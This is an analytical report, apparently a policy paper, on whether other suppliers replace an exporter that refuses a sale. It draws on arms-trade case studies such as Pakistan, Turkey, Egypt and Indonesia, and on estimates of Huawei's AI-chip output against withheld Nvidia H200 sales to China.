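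Few countries can build an advanced fighter, and a fighter needs far more support than a rifle. A researcher from CAAT told the same committee that 6,500 employees of the British manufacturer BAE Systems were in Saudi Arabia supporting its air force. Another country could not reproduce that operation within a year.

As a doctoral candidate at Georgetown University, US Air Force pilot Ray Rounds measured how often countries change their source of fighter aircraft. *Sourcing Air Supremacy* (Rounds, 2019) reports a change in only 22 of 294 cases after 1991, or about 7%. Earlier studies, using the standard arms-transfer database from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), had found the fighter trade spreading among more sellers. Rounds thinks second-hand aircraft explain the difference and classified those sales in a new way, so the low figure depends partly on that classification.

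The 7% also doesn't measure how often buyers switch after a refusal, since many of the buyers presumably got what they wanted from their usual supplier. If suppliers had refused only 14 of the 294 and seven of those had switched, half of all refusals would have led to a switch, even though switching was rare overall. Rounds traces seven or eight of the 22 changes to a serious threat combined with an unreliable supply. This complicates Catrina's point that a country in danger has more to lose from a break with its supplier, because such a country also has more reason to leave a supplier it can't trust.

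Richard Johnson's *Decision-Making in the Arms of a Dependent Relationship* (2020) covered a wider range of weapons over a longer period. It analysed changes in the suppliers of major weapon systems between 1955 and 2007 using logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the probability of an event. Johnson argued that dependent buyers often don't need to leave a supplier before it can exploit them, because a supplier that uses its leverage damages its relations with current and future customers. Arms sales can also be a sign of political support that both sides value.

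The results varied by type of exporter and weapon. For self-propelled guns and support helicopters, dependence made no substantive difference to how likely buyers were to switch. Johnson had no data on spare parts, so the analysis leaves out one of the strongest ties on Catrina's list. *The role and capabilities of major weapon systems transferred* (Johnson, 2017) had already criticised studies that add up the value of all weapons, because different weapons suit different wars. There is little reason to expect a single replacement rate for all arms.

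### Pakistan

Of the two countries in the Stimson brief, Pakistan fits the replacement claim better. The US government cut or suspended military assistance to Pakistan several times, notably over its nuclear weapons programme and after military coups. Using SIPRI's data, the Stimson Center found that Pakistan's arms imports from China jumped during these suspensions. China has been Pakistan's largest supplier since the 1960s, accounting for more than 40% of its arms imports.

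Throughout the Cold War, however, the Chinese weapons were largely small arms and other equipment less advanced than the American weapons. The Stimson Center regards the Soviet Union as the only exporter with technology comparable to America's, but Pakistan bought almost nothing from the Soviets even when American supplies shrank, because changing sides in the Cold War was difficult. China also sold weapons to Pakistan when the United States was selling them, so only the increase in Chinese sales during an American suspension can count as replacement.

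China has since become a much closer substitute. It makes the JF-17 fighter jointly with Pakistan, and the two countries have secretly worked together to copy American equipment. According to Dawn's *Pakistan’s arms imports ‘grow 66pc with Chinese help’* (2026), which reports SIPRI's figures, Pakistan's arms imports grew by 66% between 2016–20 and 2021–25, and China's share of them rose from 73% to 80%. This implies that imports from China grew by roughly 80% and imports from everyone else by roughly a quarter. A Cold War prediction that China would sell Pakistan equally advanced aircraft would have been wrong for decades, but would be much closer to the truth now.

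American suspensions probably explain some of this shift, but we can't tell how much. The United States was also strengthening its defence ties with India, Pakistan's main rival, while China was building commercial and diplomatic ties with Pakistan and improving its own weapons. Pakistan has kept its American F-16 fighters, which date from a deal with the Reagan administration, and has made limited concessions to the United States to keep them supplied. This suggests that Chinese aircraft are not full replacements.

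### Turkey

In 1975 the US Congress imposed an arms embargo on Turkey, a NATO ally, after Turkish forces occupied part of Cyprus. The embargo caused a severe shortage, which led Turkey to invest in its own arms industry, and it kept investing after the embargo ended in 1978. In the decades since, the share of defence equipment it buys abroad has fallen from 70% to 30%, and it has become a major arms exporter. This looks like induced supply, though a three-year embargo can hardly explain everything that happened over the next four decades. Later disputes with Washington, including several over the Kurds, gave Turkey more reasons to make its own arms.

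Most of the arms that Turkey still imported came from Western countries. The United States remained its largest supplier, and when American deliveries fell, Turkey bought overwhelmingly from other NATO countries. Its imports from America's rivals did not rise dramatically.

The Stimson Center uses this to counter the fear that a refused customer will align with a rival. It is good evidence against that fear, but it doesn't refute the claim that someone else will sell. If Congress wanted to keep weapons from Turkish forces, a weapon from another NATO country would have defeated that purpose as much as a Russian one. Agreement among the allies limits this kind of replacement. When Turkey attacked Kurdish groups in northern Syria in 2019, several EU countries suspended their own arms exports. That left Turkey with few suppliers of equipment compatible with the rest of its forces.

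Turkey did buy one major system from Russia, the S-400 air defence missile, but analysts disagree about what the purchase shows. In *The Case Against Arms Embargos, Even for Saudi Arabia* (2019), Rounds blames it on American reluctance to share the technology of the competing Patriot missile. The Stimson Center emphasises that the United States then expelled Turkey from the programme to build the F-35 fighter, and that Turkey responded by pressing for more American F-16s. As of 2023, Turkey had left the S-400 inactive for fear of further sanctions. Turkish officials threatened to buy Russian Su-35 fighters instead, but many observers took this as bargaining, since Turkey had more F-16s than any country except the United States and had invested heavily in making and maintaining them. Both accounts can be right, because a buyer can replace one system and still depend on its old supplier for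 most of the others.

### Buyers that went to a rival

Rounds finds stronger evidence in Egypt and Indonesia. The United States suspended deliveries of F-16s to Egypt in 2013, after the army removed President Mohamed Morsi. Egypt had bought only American fighters for more than three decades, but in 2015 it agreed to buy nearly 50 Russian MiG-29s and more than two dozen French Rafales. The United States lifted the suspension that year, although Egypt's policies had barely changed.

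The United States imposed an arms embargo on Indonesia in 1999 over the army's violence in East Timor. Indonesia had never imported Russian arms, but in 2003 it announced a deal for Russian Su-27 and Su-30 fighters. It kept buying from Russia after the embargo ended in 2005, and it later agreed to buy 11 Su-35s, a more advanced fighter, even though the United States had offered 24 F-16s. Rounds concludes that when a supplier uses a cut-off to force a change in policy, the buyer often spreads its orders among more suppliers instead.

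Miller and Binder (2019), in *The Case for Arms Embargoes Against Uncooperative Partners*, reply that the Egyptian suspension was a poor test. American officials soon told the Egyptians that the aid would return, and some of it, including maintenance, never stopped. This is a good defence of embargoes as a way to apply pressure, but it doesn't answer the objection that buyers will find other suppliers, since Egypt went to Russia and France even though the cut-off was partial.

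A better objection is that Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had long wanted more suppliers. Some of the 2015 purchases might have happened anyway, in which case the suspension changed only their timing or size. The evidence that American restrictions caused the purchases is stronger for Indonesia, which had no history of buying from Russia and gave those restrictions as its reason for starting.

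Egypt took about two years to reach an agreement with a new supplier and Indonesia took about four, not counting the wait for the first delivery. That is too slow to help an army in the middle of a campaign, but the change of supplier had lasting effects. Trained crews and spare parts make a buyer slow to leave its first supplier, and they will also tie it to the second. By the time the United States offered Indonesia F-16s again, it was competing with a Russian supplier that its own withdrawal had helped to bring in.

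### Whether other sellers would hold back

Replacing a supplier also requires another willing seller, and there is plenty of evidence that such sellers exist. *Business as Usual* (Perlo-Freeman, 2021) examined how the eleven largest arms exporters treated countries at war, covering 30 conflicts since 2000 that killed at least 1,000 people in a year. Each exporter except the Netherlands fought in or supplied arms for at least half of these conflicts. India bought from all eleven except China, its military rival. Perlo-Freeman, who was also the CAAT researcher at the parliamentary hearing, found no clear case in which an exporter abandoned a major customer because war broke out. Western exporters did impose some embargoes, but mostly on countries that bought little from them.

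A simple count could mislead because countries at war differ from others in wealth and military spending. Perlo-Freeman also ran a regression for each exporter, using data on 162 possible buyers from 1990 to 2018. Each regression estimated the probability that the exporter would deliver any major weapons to a country in a given year, allowing for the country's military spending, the size of its economy, its imports from other suppliers and whether it was a recent customer. War did not reduce this probability for any of the eleven exporters, and it raised Russia's substantially. Countries at war also imported more arms overall. Perlo-Freeman infers that the additional weapons came mainly from Russia or from smaller exporters outside the study.

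These results are evidence against the idea that one seller's restraint will spread by itself. They don't show how much of the lost supply other sellers would replace, because the large exporters almost never withdrew from a market that mattered to them. The regressions also measure only whether a delivery took place, so they would miss an exporter that halved its sales.

One finding counts against the idea that buyers could easily replace a supplier. For all eleven exporters, being a recent customer was among the strongest predictors of a sale. Many exporters were willing to arm countries at war, but most did not use a war to win customers they had not already been supplying.

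### Why the cases can't give a replacement rate

Governments don't choose at random whom to cut off, and this selection can distort the record in either direction. Western exporters tend to withhold arms from small, poor customers, for whom few other sellers compete, so replacement will look rarer than it would be for a rich customer such as Saudi Arabia. But suppliers don't need to suspend sales when a threat is enough. If buyers who can't go elsewhere give in early, most cut-offs will involve buyers who can, and replacement will look more common than it is. Rounds raises selection as a possible explanation for the failed bargaining with Indonesia, Egypt and Kuwait.

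Suppliers also usually suspend deliveries during a quarrel with the buyer. Egypt's generals had reason to distrust Washington in 2013 whether or not the F-16s arrived, so we can't attribute all their later purchases to the suspension.

Allied suppliers' decisions aren't independent. Rounds argued that Saudi Arabia could respond to an American embargo by relying on its Eurofighter and Tornado aircraft. But European countries build both jointly, and one partner can obstruct another's sales. Germany held up British attempts to sell the Tornado to Saudi Arabia for more than two years, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Towards a world with a greatly reduced arms trade?*. An American embargo could therefore have much more effect if the Europeans joined it than if they kept supplying Saudi Arabia.

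Four countries are too few to average out such differences. The Stimson Center calls for a large statistical study of what America's partners bought after it reduced supplies to them. Johnson and Rounds studied changes of supplier in general, which is a different question. Without the study Stimson calls for, there isn't enough evidence for a minister to say that a buyer will certainly go elsewhere, or for a campaigner to say that it can't.

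### Influence and replacement

Governments often defend a sale by saying both that someone else would make it and that selling gives them influence over the buyer. The British government has said both about Saudi Arabia. When Mark Garnier, a former trade minister, raised the argument at the 2020 parliamentary hearing, without endorsing it, the "someone else" was Russia. (Russia is a less convincing alternative now. Its arms exports fell by nearly two-thirds between 2016–20 and 2021–25, as Dawn reports, while America's share of the world total reached 42%, according to SIPRI (2026).)

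The Stimson Center argues in a brief that two defences of arms sales conflict, namely that sales give the seller leverage and that another supplier would step in if the seller withdrew. A seller's leverage comes from what the buyer would lose if deliveries stopped. A buyer that can easily switch suppliers would lose little, so it has no reason to make concessions. If a buyer would make large concessions to keep its supplier, it must expect switching to be painful, which means another seller could not simply take over. The center also finds it odd to assume that Russia or China would gain firm control of a customer by replacing the United States, if decades of American arms sales have given Washington only unreliable influence.

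The best reply is that a supplier's influence can be partial, because switching suppliers may be difficult enough that a buyer will make small concessions to avoid it, but not large ones. Miller and Binder report that in 2005 the United States suspended a joint weapons project with Israel and persuaded it to cancel a sale of drone equipment to China. They also report that Egypt promised to settle a criminal case against 41 foreign aid and advocacy workers, and to suspend military cooperation with North Korea, in return for $195 million in withheld military aid. But no suspension reversed the Egyptian coup, and Miller and Binder accept that a government will rarely give way on something it considers vital to its survival.

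Some statistical evidence also supports the idea that suppliers had partial influence. *Arms Transfer Dependence and Foreign Policy Conflict* (Kinsella 1998) studied nine states with long-running rivalries during the Cold War. For some of them, arms shipments encouraged more hostile foreign policies, but dependence on the supplier moderated this tendency. Realistic changes in hostility were modest, at 5 to 25% of its average level. This offers a seller limited reassurance, because the weapons that gave the supplier influence over the buyer could also make the buyer more aggressive.

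A government can have partial influence over a buyer only if other suppliers could replace just part of what it sells, so a government that relies on this influence can no longer say that refusing would make no difference. It should also show that its sales give it influence over the buyer, because sales can instead give the buyer influence over the seller. Isbister told the British committee that Spain had refused Saudi Arabia a fairly small arms deal over the war in Yemen, but quickly backed down when the Saudis threatened to take a much larger naval order elsewhere.

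A seller can also argue that its influence over a buyer grows as the buyer uses its equipment. When Poland was choosing a new fighter in the early 2000s, it could have bought from several countries. It chose the American F-16 in 2003, in a deal that brought more than $6 billion of investment to its industry. Rounds reports that Polish factories now make parts of American aircraft, which gives Poland a strong reason to keep buying them. For a new customer, the two defences are therefore compatible, because "someone else will sell it" can be true before the first sale and "we have influence" can become true some years later. This argument doesn't apply to Saudi Arabia, whose air force had already become dependent on American and British support over several decades.

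## How many AI chips other makers can supply

Unlike the arms cases, disputes over AI chips usually concern one buyer, China, and one alternative seller, Huawei. Huawei publishes little about how many AI chips it makes, so analysts estimate the number from the parts that go into them.

### From wafers to finished chips

An AI chip is a package of several parts. Processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold data and feed it to the dies very quickly. A maker needs both, so whichever is scarcer limits output:

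chips = p × the smaller of (W × G × y / d) and (M / m)

W is the number of silicon wafers a factory processes, G is the number of dies that fit on a wafer, y is the yield (the share of dies that work), and d is the number of dies in each chip. M is the supply of memory stacks, m is the number of stacks each chip needs, and p is the share of chips that survive assembly.

Yield falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI, a research group, gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip. If 70% of those dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. This probably explains why Huawei moved to smaller dies in its Ascend line of AI chips. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400. At that defect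 rate, 18% of the larger dies and 35% of the smaller ones would work. A standard wafer has room for about 106 of the larger dies or 177 of the smaller, ignoring waste at the edge, so it would provide enough working dies for about nine 910Cs or 31 of the 950s.

Each 910C needs eight 16-gigabyte memory stacks, so two million stacks are enough for at most 250,000 chips, however many dies the factory makes.

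Chips also differ in computing power, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), measured against the Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second. The 910C doesn't support 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares it at 16 bits. An Ascend 950 counts as about 0.5 H100e and a 910C as about 0.8. The conversion ignores memory, software and the links between chips. Epoch AI thinks it overstates the performance of chips from Huawei, whose software is far less mature than Nvidia's.

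### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It reached this figure by adding up the memory available from each source. The last column below applies Epoch AI's conversion to each group of chips.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
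| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

About a third of these chips use foreign memory, and that third provides about 43% of the total computing power. Huang's description of "a chip that they can make themselves" is therefore only partly true of Huawei's current output. Many of the processor dies in the 910C were also foreign, and reportedly came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026, and calls its estimate of smuggling highly speculative.

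By the same estimate, Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 23 million H100s. Huawei will make a quarter as many chips, each with roughly a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip, so its total will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share is at most 6%.

Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, also make AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese computing output, which implies a national total of around 1.1 million H100e.

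Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Huawei could make the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), or 1% of Nvidia's output. That is barely more than Huawei's total for 2026, because the 2028 forecast excludes smuggled memory and chips that don't use HBM. Even at the extremes of the estimates, Nvidia's output would be more than 20 times Huawei's. By then, memory would be less of a problem for Huawei, but its weaker chips would be a bigger one, because its factories can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines and Nvidia's chips are improving faster.

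Epoch AI also sketched an optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese memory makers start two million wafers a month and give 30% of them to HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e. That is 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but 14 to 20 times what Huawei makes now. The claim that Huawei can supply China could therefore be mostly false in 2026 and much closer to the truth in 2030, even if Huawei's output stays far below Nvidia's.

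### Why the estimates differ

McGuire used a simpler method in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. McGuire assumed a number of chips for each year, based on published estimates for 2025, and multiplied it by the performance per chip in Huawei's published plans. The "high" case is double the median one. A few months earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had modelled wafers and memory separately in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Dylan Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

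| Estimate of Huawei's output | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | Under 3% |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | About 4% |
| Patel and colleagues, with the HBM limit | 805,000 | 300,000 | Not given |
| Patel and colleagues, if HBM were no limit | 1.2 million | Over 5 million | Not given |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% |

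McGuire notes that the US Commerce Department put China's total for 2025 at only 200,000. McGuire presented 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption for that year, but it matches the central estimates of the other two.

Memory supply makes the biggest difference. Patel and colleagues think China can make plenty of processor dies. They expected SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that for Ascend dies, it could make tens of millions a year. But they expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, and they thought CXMT would make only about two million stacks in 2026. So they forecast either 300,000 chips or more than five million for 2026, depending entirely on whether Huawei could get enough memory.

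Epoch AI's later estimate shows where that forecast went wrong. Patel and colleagues thought Chinese HBM would support 250,000 to 300,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's 240,000. But the foreign stockpile lasted longer than they expected, and Huawei redesigned half its output to use slower memory. Patel and colleagues had mentioned that option but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei aimed the 950PR at the stage of running a model in which the chip reads the user's input, which depends less on memory speed. A shortage of one part limits only the designs that need it, and clusters got round the supercomputer controls of the 1990s in a similar way.

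Small timing assumptions also matter. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip, and it assumes that CXMT reaches each year's forecast capacity only in December. Together, these assumptions cut the estimate of chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Without them, the estimate for Huawei would be about 700,000 chips higher.

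The agreement on a share of about 4% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates aren't independent. Epoch AI takes its memory wafer figures from SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI has one outside check, a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026.

### The right yardstick

To make up for a government's refusal to license Nvidia's sales to China, Huawei would need to supply only as much as China would otherwise have received from Nvidia. Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's worldwide output shows instead whether Huawei could replace Nvidia everywhere.

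The best chip the United States has licensed for China is Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 and faster memory. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026), for a total of about a million. McGuire had considered a figure of three million H200s in 2026. The table compares these quantities with Huawei's 880,000 H100e.

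| H200s withheld from China | Huawei's 2026 output as a share of them | Fall in combined supply if Huawei makes no extra chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million (McGuire's scenario) | 29% | 77% |
| 1 million (ten buyers' full allowance) | 88% | 53% |
| 600,000 (chips in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026) | 147% | 41% |

The chips Huawei makes in a year have more total computing power than all the H200s in the Hong Kong warehouses, but Huawei makes them whether or not the H200s arrive. If the United States withheld the 600,000 H200s and Huawei made no more than before, China would get 880,000 H100e instead of nearly 1.5 million.

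The evidence suggests that Huawei could make very few extra chips in the short run. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that limited production capacity prevents Huawei from meeting demand. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were in short supply. Sellers have reasons to blame shortages for price rises, but Huawei also admitted publicly, at its annual conference in September, that supply couldn't keep up (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). If so, Huawei's elasticity of supply is close to zero, and so is the replacement rate. Reaching a rate of just 20% on 600,000 H200s would take about 240,000 extra 950DTs, as many as Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM can support in all of 2026.

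Huawei could respond by outbidding Cambricon and others for Chinese HBM, but those companies would then make fewer chips, and China's total would barely change. It could also build more chips with slower memory, which would raise the total, but those chips would suit fewer uses.

Patel and colleagues doubt that refusals lead to much new supply in the long run, because China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the American controls and will continue until it succeeds. If so, Huawei's growth by 2030 would happen without refusals. Epoch AI suggests that refusals could help Huawei, because Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to use its Ascend chips, which exposes faults that Huawei can fix. That could improve Huawei's software more than it increases the number of chips, and Epoch AI thinks the process has only just begun.

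The number of chips an American ban would withhold also depends on the Chinese government, which has restricted H200 imports to reduce dependence on American technology. The 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. As late as July, an American official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s and gave no reason. An American ban during those months would have withheld far fewer than a million chips, because Beijing was already keeping most of them out.

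How much other makers could supply also depends on who refuses. If only Nvidia refused, another American company might apply for the licences. McGuire estimates that the AI chips Google made in 2025 had about a third of the total computing power of Nvidia's, which is still many times that of Huawei's. A US government ban would also cover the other American companies, leaving Huawei and its Chinese competitors as the main alternative.

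### Auditing the H200

According to McGuire, the Trump administration approved H200 sales in December 2025 partly because it feared that Huawei was becoming a viable competitor. That is close to a claim of foreign availability, which can be checked against the four criteria in the American export rules. Suppose Nvidia asked in December 2026 for a finding that China could get a chip comparable to the H200 elsewhere.

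The first criterion, that the rival product be available in fact, is met. Huawei sells Ascend chips in China and says it has shipped more than 1,000 systems of linked chips to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in one data centre. That is half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, but the criterion concerns only whether China has the product.

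Huawei's 950 probably counts as foreign supply, since its processor dies come mainly from SMIC and much of its memory comes from CXMT. The 910C is doubtful because the United States can cut off its source of dies by enforcing its own controls. A teardown found dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. None of these suppliers is American, but US rules bar TSMC from making such dies for Huawei, and Huawei got around the rules by ordering through another company.

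Neither Nvidia nor the government has published a figure for how many chips China's military needs, so it is unproven that Huawei can make enough, though it could well be able to. McGuire puts the largest AI data centre operating in late 2025 at about 275,000 H200s, and all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would together have about three times that computing power on paper. If the control is meant to limit Chinese AI as a whole, as McGuire describes it, Huawei's output is plainly too small, because Chinese companies still want far more chips than Huawei can make.

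Huawei's Ascend chips do not meet the standard of comparable quality. The 950DT has half the H200's peak speed and slower memory. The 910C has about 80% of the H200's speed on paper, but DeepSeek researchers found that it performed only 60% as well as an H100. The rules also require comparing function and maintainability, where the gap is wider. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Chinese developers use Ascend chips more for running finished models than for training them, and the gap is smaller for that use.

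An item has to meet all four criteria, so the claim fails for the H200, though that could change soon. McGuire expected no Huawei chip to beat the H200 until the Ascend 960 in late 2027, but Huawei now plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of that year. Huawei says each generation doubles the computing power of the last, which would give the 960 the same rated computing power as the H200. *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, reports that the 960DT will also have 288 gigabytes of memory with 2.4 times the bandwidth of the 950. The rules count only current supply, so Nvidia could not use the chip to support the claim until Huawei was making it in quantity and customers had trained models on it.

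The result could also differ for a weaker American chip, such as the H20, previously the best chip the United States allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, but the 910C and the 950 are both faster than the H20. Patel and colleagues thought the 910C was arguably comparable to the H20, even though Nvidia's software was much better. The claim that China can make its own chips is therefore a much stronger argument for selling H20s than for selling H200s.

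### Whether Huawei could supply other countries

Supporters of chip exports also say that if American companies don't sell to the Gulf or Southeast Asia, Huawei will. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei offered buyers in both regions a couple of thousand chips in 2025. The company offered only its second-best model because it was making too few 910Cs, and it completed no sales. The United States planned to sell 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to the United Arab Emirates that year. McGuire calculates that these had half the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in 2025, even on the high estimate of Huawei's production.

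Huawei's offers have improved since then. In August 2026 it bid to supply Egypt with 2,008 chips, at least 1,408 of them from its newest series. If it wins, this will be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips, but the order has only about as much computing power as a few hundred top Nvidia processors. *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that in September Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei for a $494 million national AI project. Malaysia had not announced a decision, and the number of chips was unclear, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026). Malaysia was considering the 910C, which Huawei builds with foreign memory that is running out.

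Huawei can probably supply a few government projects, and a government that wants to keep Chinese equipment out of a particular ministry has reason to worry about those projects. Replacing American companies across a region would take far more chips. If Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 output, it would supply about 88,000 H100e, the equivalent of roughly 23,000 average Nvidia chips. Every chip it sent to Malaysia to replace Nvidia's would mean one fewer for China, so the world's total would stay the same.

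A larger test may now be under way. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, after new American restrictions took effect. It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary. If it lasts, comparing Huawei's 2027 deliveries to those countries with the orders Nvidia's customers lost will give a rough replacement rate for the region.

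Selling H200s to China could even increase Huawei's exports. McGuire argues that Chinese companies with plenty of H200s at home could spare Ascend chips for export, or could use the American chips to build data centres abroad. If American officials approve the sales on the grounds that Huawei would otherwise supply China, Huawei might then compete harder in the Gulf.

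## How the Chinese chip market responded to restrictions

The output estimates suggest that Huawei can replace only part of what Nvidia might sell in China. Chinese buyers' behaviour provides a separate check on this, because they know better than outside analysts how well Huawei's Ascend chips meet their needs. Since 2022 they have switched suppliers, paid higher prices, rented computers abroad and bought smuggled chips. Their choices are hard to interpret because the US and Chinese governments have both restricted the trade.

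### Restrictions on both sides

- October 2022: The United States began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. It had already restricted sales to Huawei in 2019.
- October 2023: The Commerce Department extended the controls to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate, as McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, recounts.
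- September 2025: China's internet regulator told Alibaba and other companies to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the American limits, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Days earlier, as Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*, notes, Beijing had found Nvidia in breach of antitrust law.
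- December 2025 and January 2026: President Trump announced on 8 December that he would allow sales of the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect on 13 January, with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips.
- May 2026: By the end of the month, American officials had approved exports of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) takes the figure from records released by a House committee, which mark the entries "Approved, not shipped".
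- July 2026: Chinese officials reportedly told several companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).
- November 2026: Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, after selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October, as AsiaOne reports. On 19 November a new American rule took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres abroad now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

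### Market share

The research firm IDC estimates that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) adds that nine of the 11 Chinese makers IDC tracks increased their shipments. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says the company had about 95% of the market before the controls.

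A rival's market share can rise even if it makes no extra chips. Suppose Nvidia sells 80 chips a year and Huawei sells 20, and Nvidia then cuts its sales to 20. Huawei's share rises from 20% to 50%, while total supply falls from 100 chips to 40. Chip counts are therefore a better measure than market share. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 chips and Huawei's rose by at most 270,000, about half as many. Other Chinese makers covered some of the rest.

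How computing power changed depends on which Nvidia chips disappeared. The H20 was the weak model that Nvidia used to sell in China, and 530,000 of them had less computing power than 90,000 H100s. If the missing chips were H20s, Huawei's extra chips would have more than replaced their computing power, at least in peak speed. If they were H200s, Huawei's extra chips would have replaced at most about 40% of it. The H20 is the right comparison for asking whether Huawei could replace what Washington still allowed in early 2025. To judge the controls as a whole, we should use the H200 or something better, because Nvidia would have sold its best chips in China if it could.

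Estimates of Nvidia's share also vary widely. Huang said in 2026 that it had dropped to zero (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026), while the brokerage Bernstein predicted about 8% for the year (ABC News, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). IDC did not specify which products its 34% covers, or whether they include the B200 and B300 (凤凰网, *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%*, 2026). Those chips are subject to American export controls, so Huang may have counted only Nvidia's own sales while IDC included chips that middlemen brought in. Huang was also lobbying to reopen the market, so he had a reason to prefer the lowest figure.

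### Revenue and prices

Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. Revenue would grow 60%, while Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output imply 88% more chips. Together, these figures imply that revenue per chip would fall from about $9,400 to $8,000, perhaps because half of the 2026 chips are 950PRs, which use slower memory. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to computing power, though it affects how much Huawei can spend on its next chips.

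The price of the 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20%. If rivals could easily make up for a supplier's withdrawal by producing more, the price should hardly move, so a rise suggests that they can't. But prices also rise when demand grows for other reasons, and Tom's Hardware links this rise to the April release of V4, a model that DeepSeek had optimised for Ascend chips. An analyst could isolate the effect of the controls by comparing the price of the same Nvidia chip inside and outside China, since worldwide growth in demand would raise both prices.

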